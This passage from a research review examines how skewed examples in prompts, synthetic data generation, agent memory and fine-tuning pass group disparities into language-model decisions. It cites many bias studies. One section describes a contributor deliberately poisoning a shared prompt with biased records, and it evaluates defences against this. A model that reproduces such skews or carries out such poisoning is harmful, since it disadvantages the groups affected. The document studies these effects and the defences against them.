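Assuming the model otherwise reproduces the perceived rates in full, 81% of the gap appears in the model's output at 95% recognition accuracy, 25% at 75% accuracy, and none at 50%. A fairly modest difference in recognition accuracy could therefore produce a threefold difference in the effect, such as 30 points versus 10.

But two datasets aren't enough to show that recognition is the reason, because they differ in many other ways. One has photographs of skin lesions, a quarter of which were malignant, while the other has X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. The models also started with different biases, and one task may have had more cases near the threshold. Any of these differences could explain a larger shift on skin lesions.

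Comparing the models on the same X-rays avoids most of these problems, but the results fit the explanation less well. A reviewer pointed out that GPT-4o seemed the most accurate at identifying sex, yet its predictions of pneumothorax varied less than the other models' did. Xu and colleagues replied that safety training may discourage GPT-4o from basing medical judgments on demographics. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and it implies that recognising a group isn't enough to make a model susceptible. It also weakens their prediction that models will become more susceptible as they get better at recognising groups, because newer models may also have more training against using what they recognise.

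Another reviewer objected that a bias analysis on the X-rays is "nonsensical" if the models can't detect the patient's sex. This seems too harsh, because a dataset like this is a useful control. If the explanation is right, the effect should be weak where recognition is poor. A better control would use the same X-rays twice, once unchanged and once with "male" or "female" written next to each image. If poor recognition limits the effect, the written label should make it much larger.

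Asking a model to name the group may also be the wrong measure. All three models refused to guess patients' race from X-rays, however the researchers worded the question, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have answered. Under the attention account, a model only has to treat images from the same group as more alike, which it could do without being able to name what they have in common.

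Recognition also varies a lot with the kind of image. *LMOD+* (2025), a benchmark of eye images, found that general multimodal models correctly identified sex about 50% of the time and age group about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier networks trained specifically on retinal photographs could predict sex. So an image can contain this information without a general model extracting it, at least when the model has no examples to learn from.

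### An early experiment with men and women

When the prompt states a person's group, the model doesn't have to infer it. In 2023, *DecodingTrust* gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rows from the Adult dataset, each of which included the person's sex. Both models are now obsolete, but the evaluation directly varied the gap in outcomes between groups, which few studies have done since.

As reported earlier, the statistical parity difference hardly changed between a gap of 0 and 0.5, then rose sharply at 1. The other measures that *DecodingTrust* reports give a fuller picture:

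| Group outcome gap in the prompt | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-3.5: equalized odds difference | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 0.057 | 72.0% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 0.062 | 78.5% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 70.5% | 0.20 | 79.0% | 0.34 |

The jump at a gap of 1 resembles what happens when a label is missing from the whole prompt. With a gap of 0.5, the demonstrations can include men and women with both outcomes, but with a gap of 1, every woman has a low income, so the favourable label is missing for women even though it is common in the prompt as a whole. This could explain the jump, but testing it would require prompts with gaps between 0.5 and 1, such as one with a single high-earning woman.

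Both models were most accurate with the most skewed prompt, even though sex gave no information about income in the test set. Someone who chose demonstrations by accuracy alone would have picked the prompt with the largest disparity. *DecodingTrust* doesn't explain the accuracy gain, and it specifies each prompt's gap between the sexes but not its overall label mix. If that mix also varied between prompts, it could have contributed to both the accuracy gain and the disparity.

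Even completely separating men and women raised the statistical parity difference by less than 20 points in either model. A group explicitly stated in the prompt therefore doesn't always have a large effect. The models may have relied instead on other evidence in each row, including education, occupation and working hours.

In a second experiment, *DecodingTrust* kept the demonstrations' gap at zero and varied their number. This time the test set itself had a gap of 0.5:

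| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-3.5: statistical parity difference | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.0% | 0.46 | 85.5% | 0.71 |
| 16 | 67.5% | 0.25 | 78.0% | 0.38 |
| 32 | 63.5% | 0.19 | 75.0% | 0.30 |

*DecodingTrust* concludes that 16 balanced examples are enough to make the predictions much fairer, but the figures allow a less favourable reading. High incomes were 50 percentage points more common among the men in this test set than among the women, so a model without errors would have a statistical parity difference of 0.50. GPT-4's predictions overstated the difference with no examples and understated it with 16 or 32.

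The equalized odds difference, which compares error rates between men and women, supports the favourable reading better. For GPT-4, it fell from 0.95 with no demonstrations to 0.27 with 16 and 0.13 with 32, so the balanced examples removed most of an extreme imbalance in its errors. For GPT-3.5, it fell from 0.49 to 0.084 with 16 demonstrations, then rose slightly to 0.10 with 32.

The loss of accuracy is partly due to the test set. Suppose half the people in it were men, and 75% of the men and 25% of the women had high incomes. A rule that predicts a high income for every man and no woman would then be right 75% of the time, the same as GPT-4's accuracy with 32 balanced demonstrations. A model that stops relying on sex loses some useful information on such a test, but would lose none on a test where men and women were equally likely to have high incomes.

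Newer studies of hiring and lending mostly change the applicant instead of the examples. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer generations of models, so results from GPT-3.5 may not apply to current models. But its prompts told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no, without giving any solved examples. Li and colleagues do put solved examples in the prompt, including one set with only favourable outcomes for the disadvantaged group, but they don't control the gap in outcomes between groups.

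### Removing the group label

A bank might respond by deleting the group from every file, but this works only if nothing else in the file indicates the group. In another version of the 16 loan cases, each file lists the applicant's district instead of their group. Seven of the eight people in group A live in the north, and seven of the eight in group B live in the south. If district makes no difference within a group, the expected approval rate is 69% in the north and 31% in the south. A model that applies those rates to new applicants, with each group split between the districts in the same way, will approve 64% of group A and 36% of group B.

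The difference is 28 points instead of 50. The calculation is the same as for imperfect recognition, since the district identifies the group with 87.5% accuracy and (2 × 0.875 − 1)² is 0.56. But the errors affect different people. They help members of group B who live in the north and hurt members of group A who live in the south, by applying the other group's record to them.

Real records can reveal a person's group even when the column that states it is removed. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tested this with models that learn from examples in a prompt but work with tables of numbers instead of text. They had the models predict the protected attribute from the remaining columns. One model, TabPFN, was right 77% of the time on a census dataset about income and 91% on one about public health insurance. Always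 guessing the larger group would have been right about 53% and 58% of the time.

Under the earlier formula, models with those accuracies would reproduce about 30% and 69% of a gap in outcomes between groups. But high accuracy doesn't always mean that a model recognizes people's groups. On a diabetes dataset, TabPFN scored 80% with an F1 score of 0.89, which is what it would get by naming the same group every time if 80% of the people belonged to it.

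Trying to remove information about the group from the other columns can make predictions less fair. Kenfack and colleagues tested a standard tool that adjusts every column until it no longer correlates with the protected attribute. TabPFN could then identify the group 100% of the time, and its statistical parity difference on the income data rose from 0.14 to 0.26.

This happens because the adjustment depends on the group. Suppose men work 5.4 hours a week more than women on average, and half the people are men. Subtracting 2.7 hours from every man's figure and adding 2.7 to every woman's makes the averages equal. But if the original figures were whole numbers, every man's now ends in .3 and every woman's in .7. A transformer can learn that pattern from the examples, but a simple linear model can't use it. When Kenfack and colleagues adjusted only the examples and left the test cases unchanged,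 TabPFN's accuracy at identifying the group fell to 54% on the income data, and its predictions became fairer than with no adjustment.

Such models also encode group information internally. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a simple classifier could predict a protected attribute from a small model's internal representation of each person with an AUC of 0.746. Training designed to remove this information reduced the AUC to 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

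Language models can draw on text as well as columns of numbers. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) found that GPT-5 could often infer gender from a name alone, but needed short biographies and posts for better estimates of age and race. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 neutral résumés into 4,000 variants for four ethnic groups and two genders in Singapore. The variants differed in details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering, without naming the group, and these details were enough to affect the models' hiring decisions.

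The same effect can appear in mortgage decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave language models real US mortgage applications that did not mention race, and compared applications from neighbourhoods with many minority residents to others. Some models made clearly different decisions for the two groups. Mistral approved both groups at almost the same rate, but it gave more reasons, and different ones, for refusing applications from minority neighbourhoods, a difference that approval rates alone would not show.

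### Recognising a group without using it

A cue that reveals a person's group doesn't always change the model's decision. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Gemma-3-12B judged 1,500 pairs of loan applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically white or a typically Black name. It approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name.

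Results like this can depend on the setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models, including some from the Gemma family, on hiring decisions. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates between races or genders. They also found directions in the models' internal states that correspond to race and gender. A model can therefore represent race and gender but use them in its decisions only with some prompts.

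Solved examples could be another such trigger. If group A usually gets approved in the examples, the model has a reason to use information it had been ignoring. The name and résumé tests don't measure this, so a model that treats both groups alike in those tests could still reproduce a gap in outcomes between groups in its examples.

Leaving out demographic information does not always make a model's predictions fairer. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared predictions from medical records with and without this information. In one set of records, including it increased the imbalance between genders and between races. In another, including it reduced the gender imbalance and the bias for Black patients but increased the bias for white patients. When the prompt gave only a patient's gender and no clinical evidence, the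 model's output sometimes put women at lower risk of diabetes than men and sometimes at higher risk. A few examples in the prompt could easily sway a model this inconsistent, though the study did not test that.

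## Can skewed examples spread through generated data and stored memory?

In the experiments so far, the skewed examples were in the prompt of the model that made the decision, but they can also affect decisions indirectly. A hospital with only 80 suitable patient records might put them in a language model's prompt, have the model write thousands of similar records, and train a conventional classifier on the result. Any skew in the original 80 could then affect the classifier through the generated records, even though it never receives the originals.

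Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, tested each step of this route. The 2026 revision covers four open models: Granite-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. Generating tabular data with language models is attractive because it works fairly well. The models were given 80 real records from the Adult dataset, and classifiers trained on the data they generated reached F1 scores of 0.64 to 0.74 on real people. Training on data from four conventional generators gave 0.45 to 0.57, and training on real data gave 0.85.

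### From examples to synthetic records

The researchers put 20 to 80 examples in the prompt and varied the share that described a chosen group. They treat the generated records as a mixture of two distributions: the model's prior, which is what it tends to generate anyway, and the distribution in the prompt. For the share of a single group, this amounts to

generated share = (1 − *w*) × prior share + *w* × prompt share

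where *w* is the weight of the prompt, from 0 to 1. Suppose 10% of the people in a model's records would normally be Black, and 60% of those in the prompt are. With a weight of 0.5, the generated share is 35%, and with a weight of 0.9 it is 55%.

Subtracting the prior share from both sides gives

generated share − prior share = *w* × (prompt share − prior share)

so the weight is the slope of a straight line. Recasens and colleagues estimate such a slope by comparing how far the prompt and the generated data each are from the prior. A slope of 0 means that the model ignores the mix in its prompt, and a slope of 1 means that it copies the mix.

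In all four models, the share of Black people in the generated data rose roughly in a straight line with their share in the prompt, and the slope grew with the number of examples. This pattern follows from Bayes' rule if the model's prior counts as a fixed number of earlier cases. The 2025 version of the paper also includes a test with ten examples, which hardly changed Granite-8B's output. People usually add examples to make synthetic data more realistic, but adding more skewed examples makes the data follow the skew more closely.

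Another experiment varied the income gap between men and women in the prompt. Half of the men had high incomes, while the share of women with high incomes ranged from none to all. The researchers told the models to write equal numbers of records for men and women, so that a change in the group mix could not explain the result. As the share of high-income women in the prompt rose, so did the share among the generated women. The share among the generated men stayed near 50%, although it shifted somewhat with Mistral-7B. Qwen-70B, the largest model, reproduced the gap most precisely, because its share for women responded most steeply and its share for men barely changed.

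A skew can also affect combinations of groups. The researchers raised the high-income rate among Black women and white men in the prompt, and lowered it among white women and Black men. If the rates are 80% and 20%, for example, and all four groups are equally large, women, men, Black people and white people each average 50%. Someone who checked sex and race separately would miss the skew. Granite-8B reproduced the pattern, more strongly when given more examples.

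The researchers had told the models to mirror the "feature-label distributions of the provided examples", so the models were partly following instructions when they copied a skew. But the skew still carried over when the researchers removed this instruction in a test with Granite-8B and Mistral-7B.

### One contributor to a shared prompt

If several banks or hospitals pool their examples in one prompt, one of them can deliberately skew the mix. Recasens and colleagues simulated this with 80 examples, of which 0%, 30% or 60% came from a contributor who wanted the data to associate one group with one outcome. The rest were real records drawn at random. The researchers had each model generate 5,000 records, then used them to train a random forest, a common type of classifier, to make predictions about real people.

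In the Compas version, the biased examples linked Black defendants with reoffending. The disparities below show how much more often the label "reoffends" went to Black defendants than to others:

| Model | Disparity in generated records: 0% biased | 30% biased | Disparity in classifier's predictions: 0% biased | 30% biased | Classifier's F1: 0% biased | 30% biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
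| Mistral-7B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

When 60% of the examples were biased, the disparity in the classifier's predictions reached 0.29 to 0.57, compared with 0.13 for a classifier trained on real data. Even in the 30% condition, 24 of the 80 examples were biased, so these figures apply to a contributor who supplies a large share of the prompt, not just a few records.

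The F1 score barely moved, so an ordinary quality check would miss the problem. In Chouldechova's data on the same risk score, 51% of Black defendants reoffended. If a classifier labels 20 more of them high-risk at random, it corrects about ten errors and wrongly labels about ten more people, so the total number of errors hardly changes.

The generated data scored worse when compared with real data column by column, but someone who has only 80 records, some of them skewed, has no reliable data for this comparison. The relationship between group and outcome also changed much more than the relationships among the other columns. Comparing outcome rates between groups in the generated data is therefore more informative than an overall quality score.

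Even that comparison can mislead a reader who checks only for large gaps. On a diabetes dataset, the biased examples linked people aged 21 to 30 with the disease, although it is rarer at that age. With 60% biased examples, Granite-8B's records became less accurate about young patients, which made the data look more equal by shrinking the difference between the age groups from 0.21 to almost nothing.

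Biased examples affect the generated data more predictably than they affect the classifier trained on it. On Adult, 60% biased examples raised the disparity in Qwen-70B's records from 0.11 to 0.36, but raised the disparity in the classifier's predictions only from 0.09 to 0.11. The Compas results are also inconsistent. For Granite-8B and a random forest, the disparity rises from 0.12 to 0.29 with 60% biased examples in the main results, but falls from 0.52 to 0.41 in a separate comparison of classifiers. In that comparison, three other types of classifier became less fair. The direction of the effect on the data is well established, but the exact figures for the classifier deserve little weight.

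Deleting race before training the classifier reduced the disparity but left a small increase, perhaps because other columns carried part of the pattern.

### Pruning the prompt to parity

Recasens and colleagues tested five defences on prompts in which 30% of the examples were biased. The most elaborate removes examples one at a time. At each step, it tries leaving out each remaining example, then removes the one whose absence brings the gap in outcomes between groups closest to zero. It stops when the gap is 0.02 or less.

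This procedure removes seven of the 16 loan cases from earlier, in which six of the eight cases in group A and two of the eight in group B were approvals. If a tie at the first step is broken one way, the procedure can leave one approval and two refusals in group A, and two approvals and four refusals in group B, so both groups have an approval rate of 33%. If the tie is broken the other way, both rates are 67%. The procedure closes the gap between the groups, but it also turns an even mix of approvals and refusals into an uneven one, and which label becomes more common depends on the arbitrary tie-break.

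These are the disparities in the classifier's predictions on Compas. The first row has no biased examples, and all the others have 30%:

| Treatment of the prompt | Granite-8B | Mixtral-8x7B | Qwen-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biased examples | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| No defence | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Random subset | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Dropping the examples most correlated with group | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
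| Pruning to parity | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Instruction to balance the outcomes | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Pruning to parity did best among the methods that select examples, and brought the disparity back to about its original level or below. The instruction seems to have worked even better for Qwen-70B, but the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.56 to 0.39. A classifier that gave everyone the same answer would not score much lower, and near-uniform answers would also explain the small disparity.

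The random subset had as many examples as the pruned prompt. With Granite-8B, it halved the classifier's disparity but did not reduce the disparity in the generated records (0.25 before and 0.26 after), which is another sign that the classifier results are noisy.

Parity in the prompt left some of the harm in place, partly because of the model's prior. Under the mixture formula, a prompt with no gap still leaves a share 1 − *w* of the gap the model would produce by itself, and pruning increases that share by shortening the prompt. With the pruned Compas prompt, Qwen-70B's records still had a disparity of 0.61. Recasens and colleagues also suggest that bias can pass through combinations of other features, which a rule about group and outcome doesn't constrain.

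A classifier can also be close to parity and still have unequal error rates across groups. With Qwen-70B on Adult, pruning reduced the classifier's statistical parity difference from 0.12 to 0.01 but raised its equal opportunity difference from 0.09 to 0.36. Among people who merited a favourable prediction, those in one group were much more likely to get it than those in the other.

When 60% of the examples were biased, a standard outlier detector used to filter out unusual examples removed 77% to 100% of the biased ones, depending on the dataset, but also 44% to 53% of the unbiased ones. On the Adult dataset, filtering widened the gap in the prompt. The detector also had to be trained on real data, and people usually generate synthetic records because they have little real data.

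Another option is to intervene while the model generates the data. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, reduce the mutual information between protected attributes, such as sex, and advantageous ones, such as a high income. Mutual information measures how much knowing one attribute helps predict another, so at zero, a record's sex would be no help in predicting its income.

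The classifier at the end of the route can itself be a language model and can write the next batch of data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned models on real data mixed with deliberately biased text that the models had written. In hiring recommendations, the bias grew over repeated rounds and eventually harmed the majority group too.

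### From past choices to stated preferences

A skew can also outlast a prompt through memory. Many AI agents save notes from earlier conversations and put the relevant ones into later prompts. The model reads these notes alongside the new case as it would read examples, even though nobody selected them for that purpose.

Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, tested memory that is still close to labelled demonstrations. They simulated 1,000 recruiters and stored which candidates each had shortlisted. GPT-4.1 summarised this history and used it to rank 20 new candidates. To measure how much attention each gender would get, the researchers gave a candidate at rank *r* a weight of 1/log₂(*r* + 1), so first place counts twice as much as third.

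The clearest result comes from lists with ten men and ten women. When the recruiter's history favoured men, the ranking raised men's share of the attention from 53% to 58%. When the history favoured women, men's share fell from 52% to 40%. Without balanced lists, the difference between the two kinds of recruiter was often larger, but the recruiters also hired for different professions. Even a search that ignored memory gave men 83% of the attention in one case and 61% in the other.

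The agent also turned past choices into general statements. According to GPT-4.1's own classification, 73% of the summaries expressed a preference for or against a gender. If a recruiter had happened to shortlist mostly men, the agent could thus record that the recruiter preferred men. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related problem called "memory bias", in which an agent makes a mistaken inference about a person once and then treats it as fact in every later interaction, although no original record contains it.

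Gharat and colleagues counted how often a less relevant candidate of the opposite gender ranked above someone from the group that the recruiter's history disfavoured. Using memory to rerank the candidates increased this count in 77% of cases, and removing explicit gender words lowered that share to 57%. Words such as "actress" and "waitress" remained, so the agent could still infer the gender of some candidates.

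Newer models may generalise more readily from past outcomes. In research that Tech Brew reported on in July 2026, models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted ethnic groups into job types more strongly than their predecessors did, after seeing only a few such outcomes.

### Prejudice in stored conversations

Memories often contain opinions instead of cases. A case such as "Group B, income 38,000, refused" includes an outcome, so anyone can count similar cases and calculate the gap between groups. A remark such as "my older colleagues never learn new software" generalizes about a whole group from a user's impression. It has no label to count, so the methods for balancing demonstrations don't apply. *Memories That Discriminate* also warns that a model's safeguards may miss a biased reading of memory when the text contains no explicit stereotype.

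Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, studied how prejudiced remarks affect an agent over 100 exchanges. In each exchange, a simulated user asked an exam question. Depending on the run, another model rewrote 0% to 30% of the questions to mention a prejudice in passing, for instance as a complaint or misplaced concern, while keeping them answerable. The agent stored every question and answer and could retrieve them later.

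After every 20 exchanges, the researchers tested the agent's decisions without storing the test. They used scenarios from a set of 3,776, covering nine domains such as race, age, religion and income. The people in each comparison differed only in their group, and the agent gave a score from 0 to 100, for example for salary or trustworthiness. The measure of bias is the standard deviation of the groups' average scores:

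bias = √[(1/*K*) Σ (average score of group *k* − mean of all groups)²]

where *K* is the number of groups. Before any conversations, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave people in their twenties, thirties and sixties average scores of 80.8, 71.8 and 59.9 in the age scenarios. The mean is 70.8 and the standard deviation is 8.5. Memory therefore added to biases that were already there.

The size of the increase depended on both the model and the memory system. With 30% biased exchanges, these were the increases after 80 exchanges:

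| Memory system | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Haiku 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 5.65 | 0.72 |
| LangMem | 2.31 | 2.43 |
| Letta | 1.72 | 0.23 |

GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.2-3B changed little over time. Ma, Wang and colleagues attribute the stability of Llama-3.2-3B, by far the smallest model in the study, to its weaker ability to pick up patterns from context. That would fit Recasens and colleagues' finding that more capable models copy a skew more precisely. However, a model that is stable when exposed to prejudiced remarks may not be stable when exposed to skewed outcomes, since safety training may teach it to discount the remarks but not the outcomes.

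An agent's bias can grow as it stores more exchanges, even if the proportion of prejudiced ones stays the same, because it retrieves memories that seem relevant to the question. If 30% of exchanges contain a prejudice, spread evenly over nine domains, the chance that at least one stored exchange contains a prejudice about age is 49% after 20 exchanges and 93% after 80. The way a system stores and retrieves text may matter too. *Recalling Too Well* found that, on scientific questions, three memory systems made models defer to users' mistaken beliefs two to four times as often as a plain chat history did.

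Prejudice about one group also affected decisions about others. When the stored remarks concerned a single domain, bias in other domains increased in 70% of comparisons. For example, remarks that described poor people as unreliable often went along with lower scores for racial minorities. Remarks about age, however, often reduced other biases. The researchers suggest that these remarks focused the model on efficiency, but they did not test this.

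The 70% figure comes from comparing a full memory with an empty one, so having any memories at all could account for part of the change. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests more strictly how irrelevant memories alter the settings that agents choose for their tools. It compares biased memories with both neutral memories and none, and counts only the shift beyond what neutral memories cause.

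Ma, Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one was a permanent instruction to ignore stereotypes and judge people only on their qualifications. With LangMem, it reduced the increase in bias by 4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% for Claude Haiku 3. Sometimes the models overcompensated in favour of marginalised groups, which also counts as bias on this measure.

The other remedy uses a separate model without memory to check stored text for bias. If it finds any, it attaches a warning that states the kind of bias and its direction, so that the deciding model can treat the remark as an opinion. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the checker, the increases in the table fell by 43% to 55%. With Llama-3.2-3B as the checker, the results were much worse, and DeepSeek-V3.1's increase with Mem0 grew from 5.65 to 6.25. Missing what prejudiced remarks imply could explain both why the small model resists them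 and why it fails to flag them.

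## Does fine-tuning on skewed data bias decisions more?

A bank with 16 past cases can fine-tune the model on them instead of putting them in a prompt. In fine-tuning, the model predicts the label of each training example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct label more likely. After many such steps, the bank can leave the examples out of the prompt because the weights hold what the model learned from them, which can include the label mix and any gap in outcomes between groups.

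There is a mathematical reason to expect fine-tuning to pick up the label mix. Training usually tries to reduce −ln(probability of the correct label), summed over the examples. Imagine a single adjustable number *b* that raises or lowers every applicant's log-odds of approval by the same amount. If *p* is an applicant's current probability of approval, a small increase in *b* changes the error at a rate of *p* − 1 for an approved applicant and *p* for a refused one. With 14 approvals and 2 refusals, the total rate is

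(sum of the 16 probabilities) − 14

Training stops moving *b* when this reaches zero, which happens when the average probability of approval is 14/16, or 87.5%. A fully trained model therefore treats the label mix of its training data as the base rate. The influence of demonstrations in a prompt follows no such rule and depends instead on how the model learned to use examples during its original training.

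### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether fine-tuning or prompting passes on more bias, researchers have to use the same model and the same examples for both, and measure bias the same way. If a model is fine-tuned on 5,000 cases but sees only 16 in a prompt, the number of cases could explain any difference in bias.

Earlier research suggested that fine-tuned models cope worse with unfamiliar kinds of data than models that learn in context. But when Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) controlled for the model, its size and the number of examples in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, the two methods generalised about equally well, with large variation in both.

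Accuracy alone can miss bias. For the model that judged video answers, accuracy stayed flat while the approval rate moved by 30 points. A good test would therefore teach a model the same skewed examples through a prompt and through fine-tuning, and report how often it predicts each label in each case. None of the experiments that compare the two methods does all of this.

### The same 16 examples, used both ways

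Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that wrote *Label Words are Anchors*, come closest to answering this question in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*. They gave 16 examples to GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, either in the prompt or as training data, and ran each experiment five times. Of the six datasets, two contain film reviews, two are for judging whether one text follows from another, and two are for classifying news articles and questions by type. Three of the datasets have two labels, and the others have three to six.

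They compared low, medium and high imbalance. In the two-label tasks, this corresponds to eight examples of each label, five against 11, and one against 15. To summarise the effect, they fitted a straight line:

score = β₀ + β₁ × imbalance

The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. The slope β₁ is the sensitivity to imbalance, and a more negative slope means a larger loss. The published slopes match a scale on which low imbalance counts as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1:

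| Model | Slope when fine-tuned | Slope in context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | −0.157 | −0.034 |
| GPT2-XL | −0.113 | −0.025 |
| GPT-J | −0.146 | −0.047 |

GPT-J thus lost 14.6 points between low and high imbalance when fine-tuned, and 4.7 points in context. Wang and colleagues conclude that label imbalance matters little to in-context learning. The scores behind the slopes are less clear-cut. These are the averages for the two-label tasks, out of 100:

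| Model and method | 8 and 8 | 5 and 11 | 1 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, fine-tuned | 52.8 | 47.8 | 36.4 |
| GPT2-Large, in context | 49.1 | 49.4 | 46.1 |
| GPT2-XL, fine-tuned | 51.7 | 46.4 | 35.3 |
| GPT2-XL, in context | 41.1 | 52.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 52.4 | 43.0 | 34.3 |
| GPT-J, in context | 52.5 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

If the test cases are evenly split between two labels, a model that always gives the same label has an F1 score of about 67 on that label and 0 on the other, so its macro-F1 is about 33. The fine-tuned models fell almost to this level, so they probably gave nearly every case the same label.

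Even with balanced examples, the fine-tuned models scored only 52 or 53, and random guessing scores about 50, so they had learned almost nothing about the tasks. The fall to 34 is therefore mostly a change from guessing both labels to guessing only one. The calculation with *b* predicts this for a model that can't tell the cases apart. After training on 15 examples of one label and one of the other, such a model gives the common label a probability of about 94% in every case. Because this is above the 50% threshold, the model chooses the common label 100% of the time.

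The in-context scores are also poor, and their averages don't show how much they vary. At the highest imbalance, GPT-J averaged 53.5 in context with a standard deviation of 20.2 points, while the standard deviation was 0.5 points when it was fine-tuned. The in-context average could combine good results with others in which the model gave only one label.

GPT2-XL's in-context scores also change in an unexpected way as the imbalance grows, rising from 41.1 to 52.6 and then falling to 39.3. A score of 41 is worse than random guessing, so the model probably favoured one label even with balanced examples. Wang and colleagues created the imbalance by reducing the number of positive examples. *Generative Calibration* found that the same model is biased towards "positive" on film reviews, so a moderate excess of negative examples may have cancelled this bias, and a large excess may have reversed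 it. The slope would barely reflect such a reversal, because the first and last scores are almost equal. The rate at which the model predicted each label would show whether this happened, but the study reports only performance.

For GPT-J, almost all of the advantage of in-context learning over fine-tuning comes from the two-label tasks. In the tasks with three or more labels, the model's score fell by 11.1 points with fine-tuning and 10.5 points with in-context learning when imbalance went from low to high.

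Wang and colleagues also tested wrong labels. As the share of wrong labels rose, GPT2-Large's slope was −0.174 when fine-tuned but only −0.094 in context. For the larger GPT-J, the slopes were nearly equal, at −0.198 and −0.187. These results suggest that small models seem so resistant in context partly because they learn little from the labels in their prompts, so they can't lose much when those labels are wrong or uneven. More capable models gain more from demonstrations and might be less resistant to a skewed set, although the researchers know of no evidence that larger models reverse the pattern.

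### Attention to a rare label

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention. In prompts with film reviews, they added up the attention to each class's label words. They then tracked the ratio between the two totals as they added examples of one class and kept the number of examples of the other fixed.

If attention were proportional to the number of examples, the ratio of total attention between the two classes would fall from about 1 with an even mix to about 0.1 with a mix of one to ten. In GPT-J, the ratio was 0.909 with the even mix and 0.913 with the most uneven one, and it changed little in the other two models. The researchers infer that each class gets roughly the same total attention, however many examples it has.

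This fits Gao and Gao's finding that heads in Qwen3-4B give matching labels a roughly fixed total amount of attention. It seems to conflict with Yu and Ananiadou, who found that a label in GPT-J gets less attention when it has one fewer demonstration. But Yu and Ananiadou measured only 12 heads that strongly affect the choice of label, while Wang and colleagues did not select particular heads. A shift in a few influential heads could be hidden in a total over many heads. The flat ratio is therefore weak evidence that the label mix does not affect the prediction.

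### Prediction rates in newer models

Newer work confirms that fine-tuning on uneven data can make a model give one answer almost every time. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026), models assigned threat levels, and "Low" was by far the most common level in the data. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, they predicted "Low" in over 90% of test cases, whatever the input. This happened even with large models (the study included Llama-3.3-70B). Accuracy was high, but macro-F1 was poor.

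The researchers then cut the training data to 111 examples per level. Macro-F1 improved substantially in every model despite the smaller training set. This is better evidence than a performance score alone because it includes a prediction rate. But the study doesn't compare fine-tuning with a prompt that contains the same uneven examples.

Models fine-tuned on skewed data do worst at predicting rare outcomes. *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors* (2025) used records of 37 smartphone activities, some very common and others below 1% of the data. A fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 on the common activities but did worse on the rare ones, even though GPT-4 had no training on this task. Since these are two different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

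### Gaps between groups after fine-tuning

An uneven label mix affects everyone who gets the rarer label. Li and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning also passes on unequal outcomes between groups by training GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on 80% of the records in the Adult, Compas and Credit datasets. They report that fine-tuning reduced the statistical parity difference by 42.3% and the equal opportunity difference by 54.0%, compared with in-context learning.

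Those figures leave out ordinary fine-tuning. They average only over versions in which the researchers had first altered the training data to reduce bias. One of these methods, Correlation Tuning, weakens the statistical link between group and outcome. Here are the statistical parity differences for GPT-4o-mini with and without it:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning after Correlation Tuning |
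|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| Adult, race | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Compas, sex | 0.224 | 0.043 |
| Compas, race | 0.432 | 0.117 |
| Credit, sex | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Credit, age | 0.057 | 0.053 |

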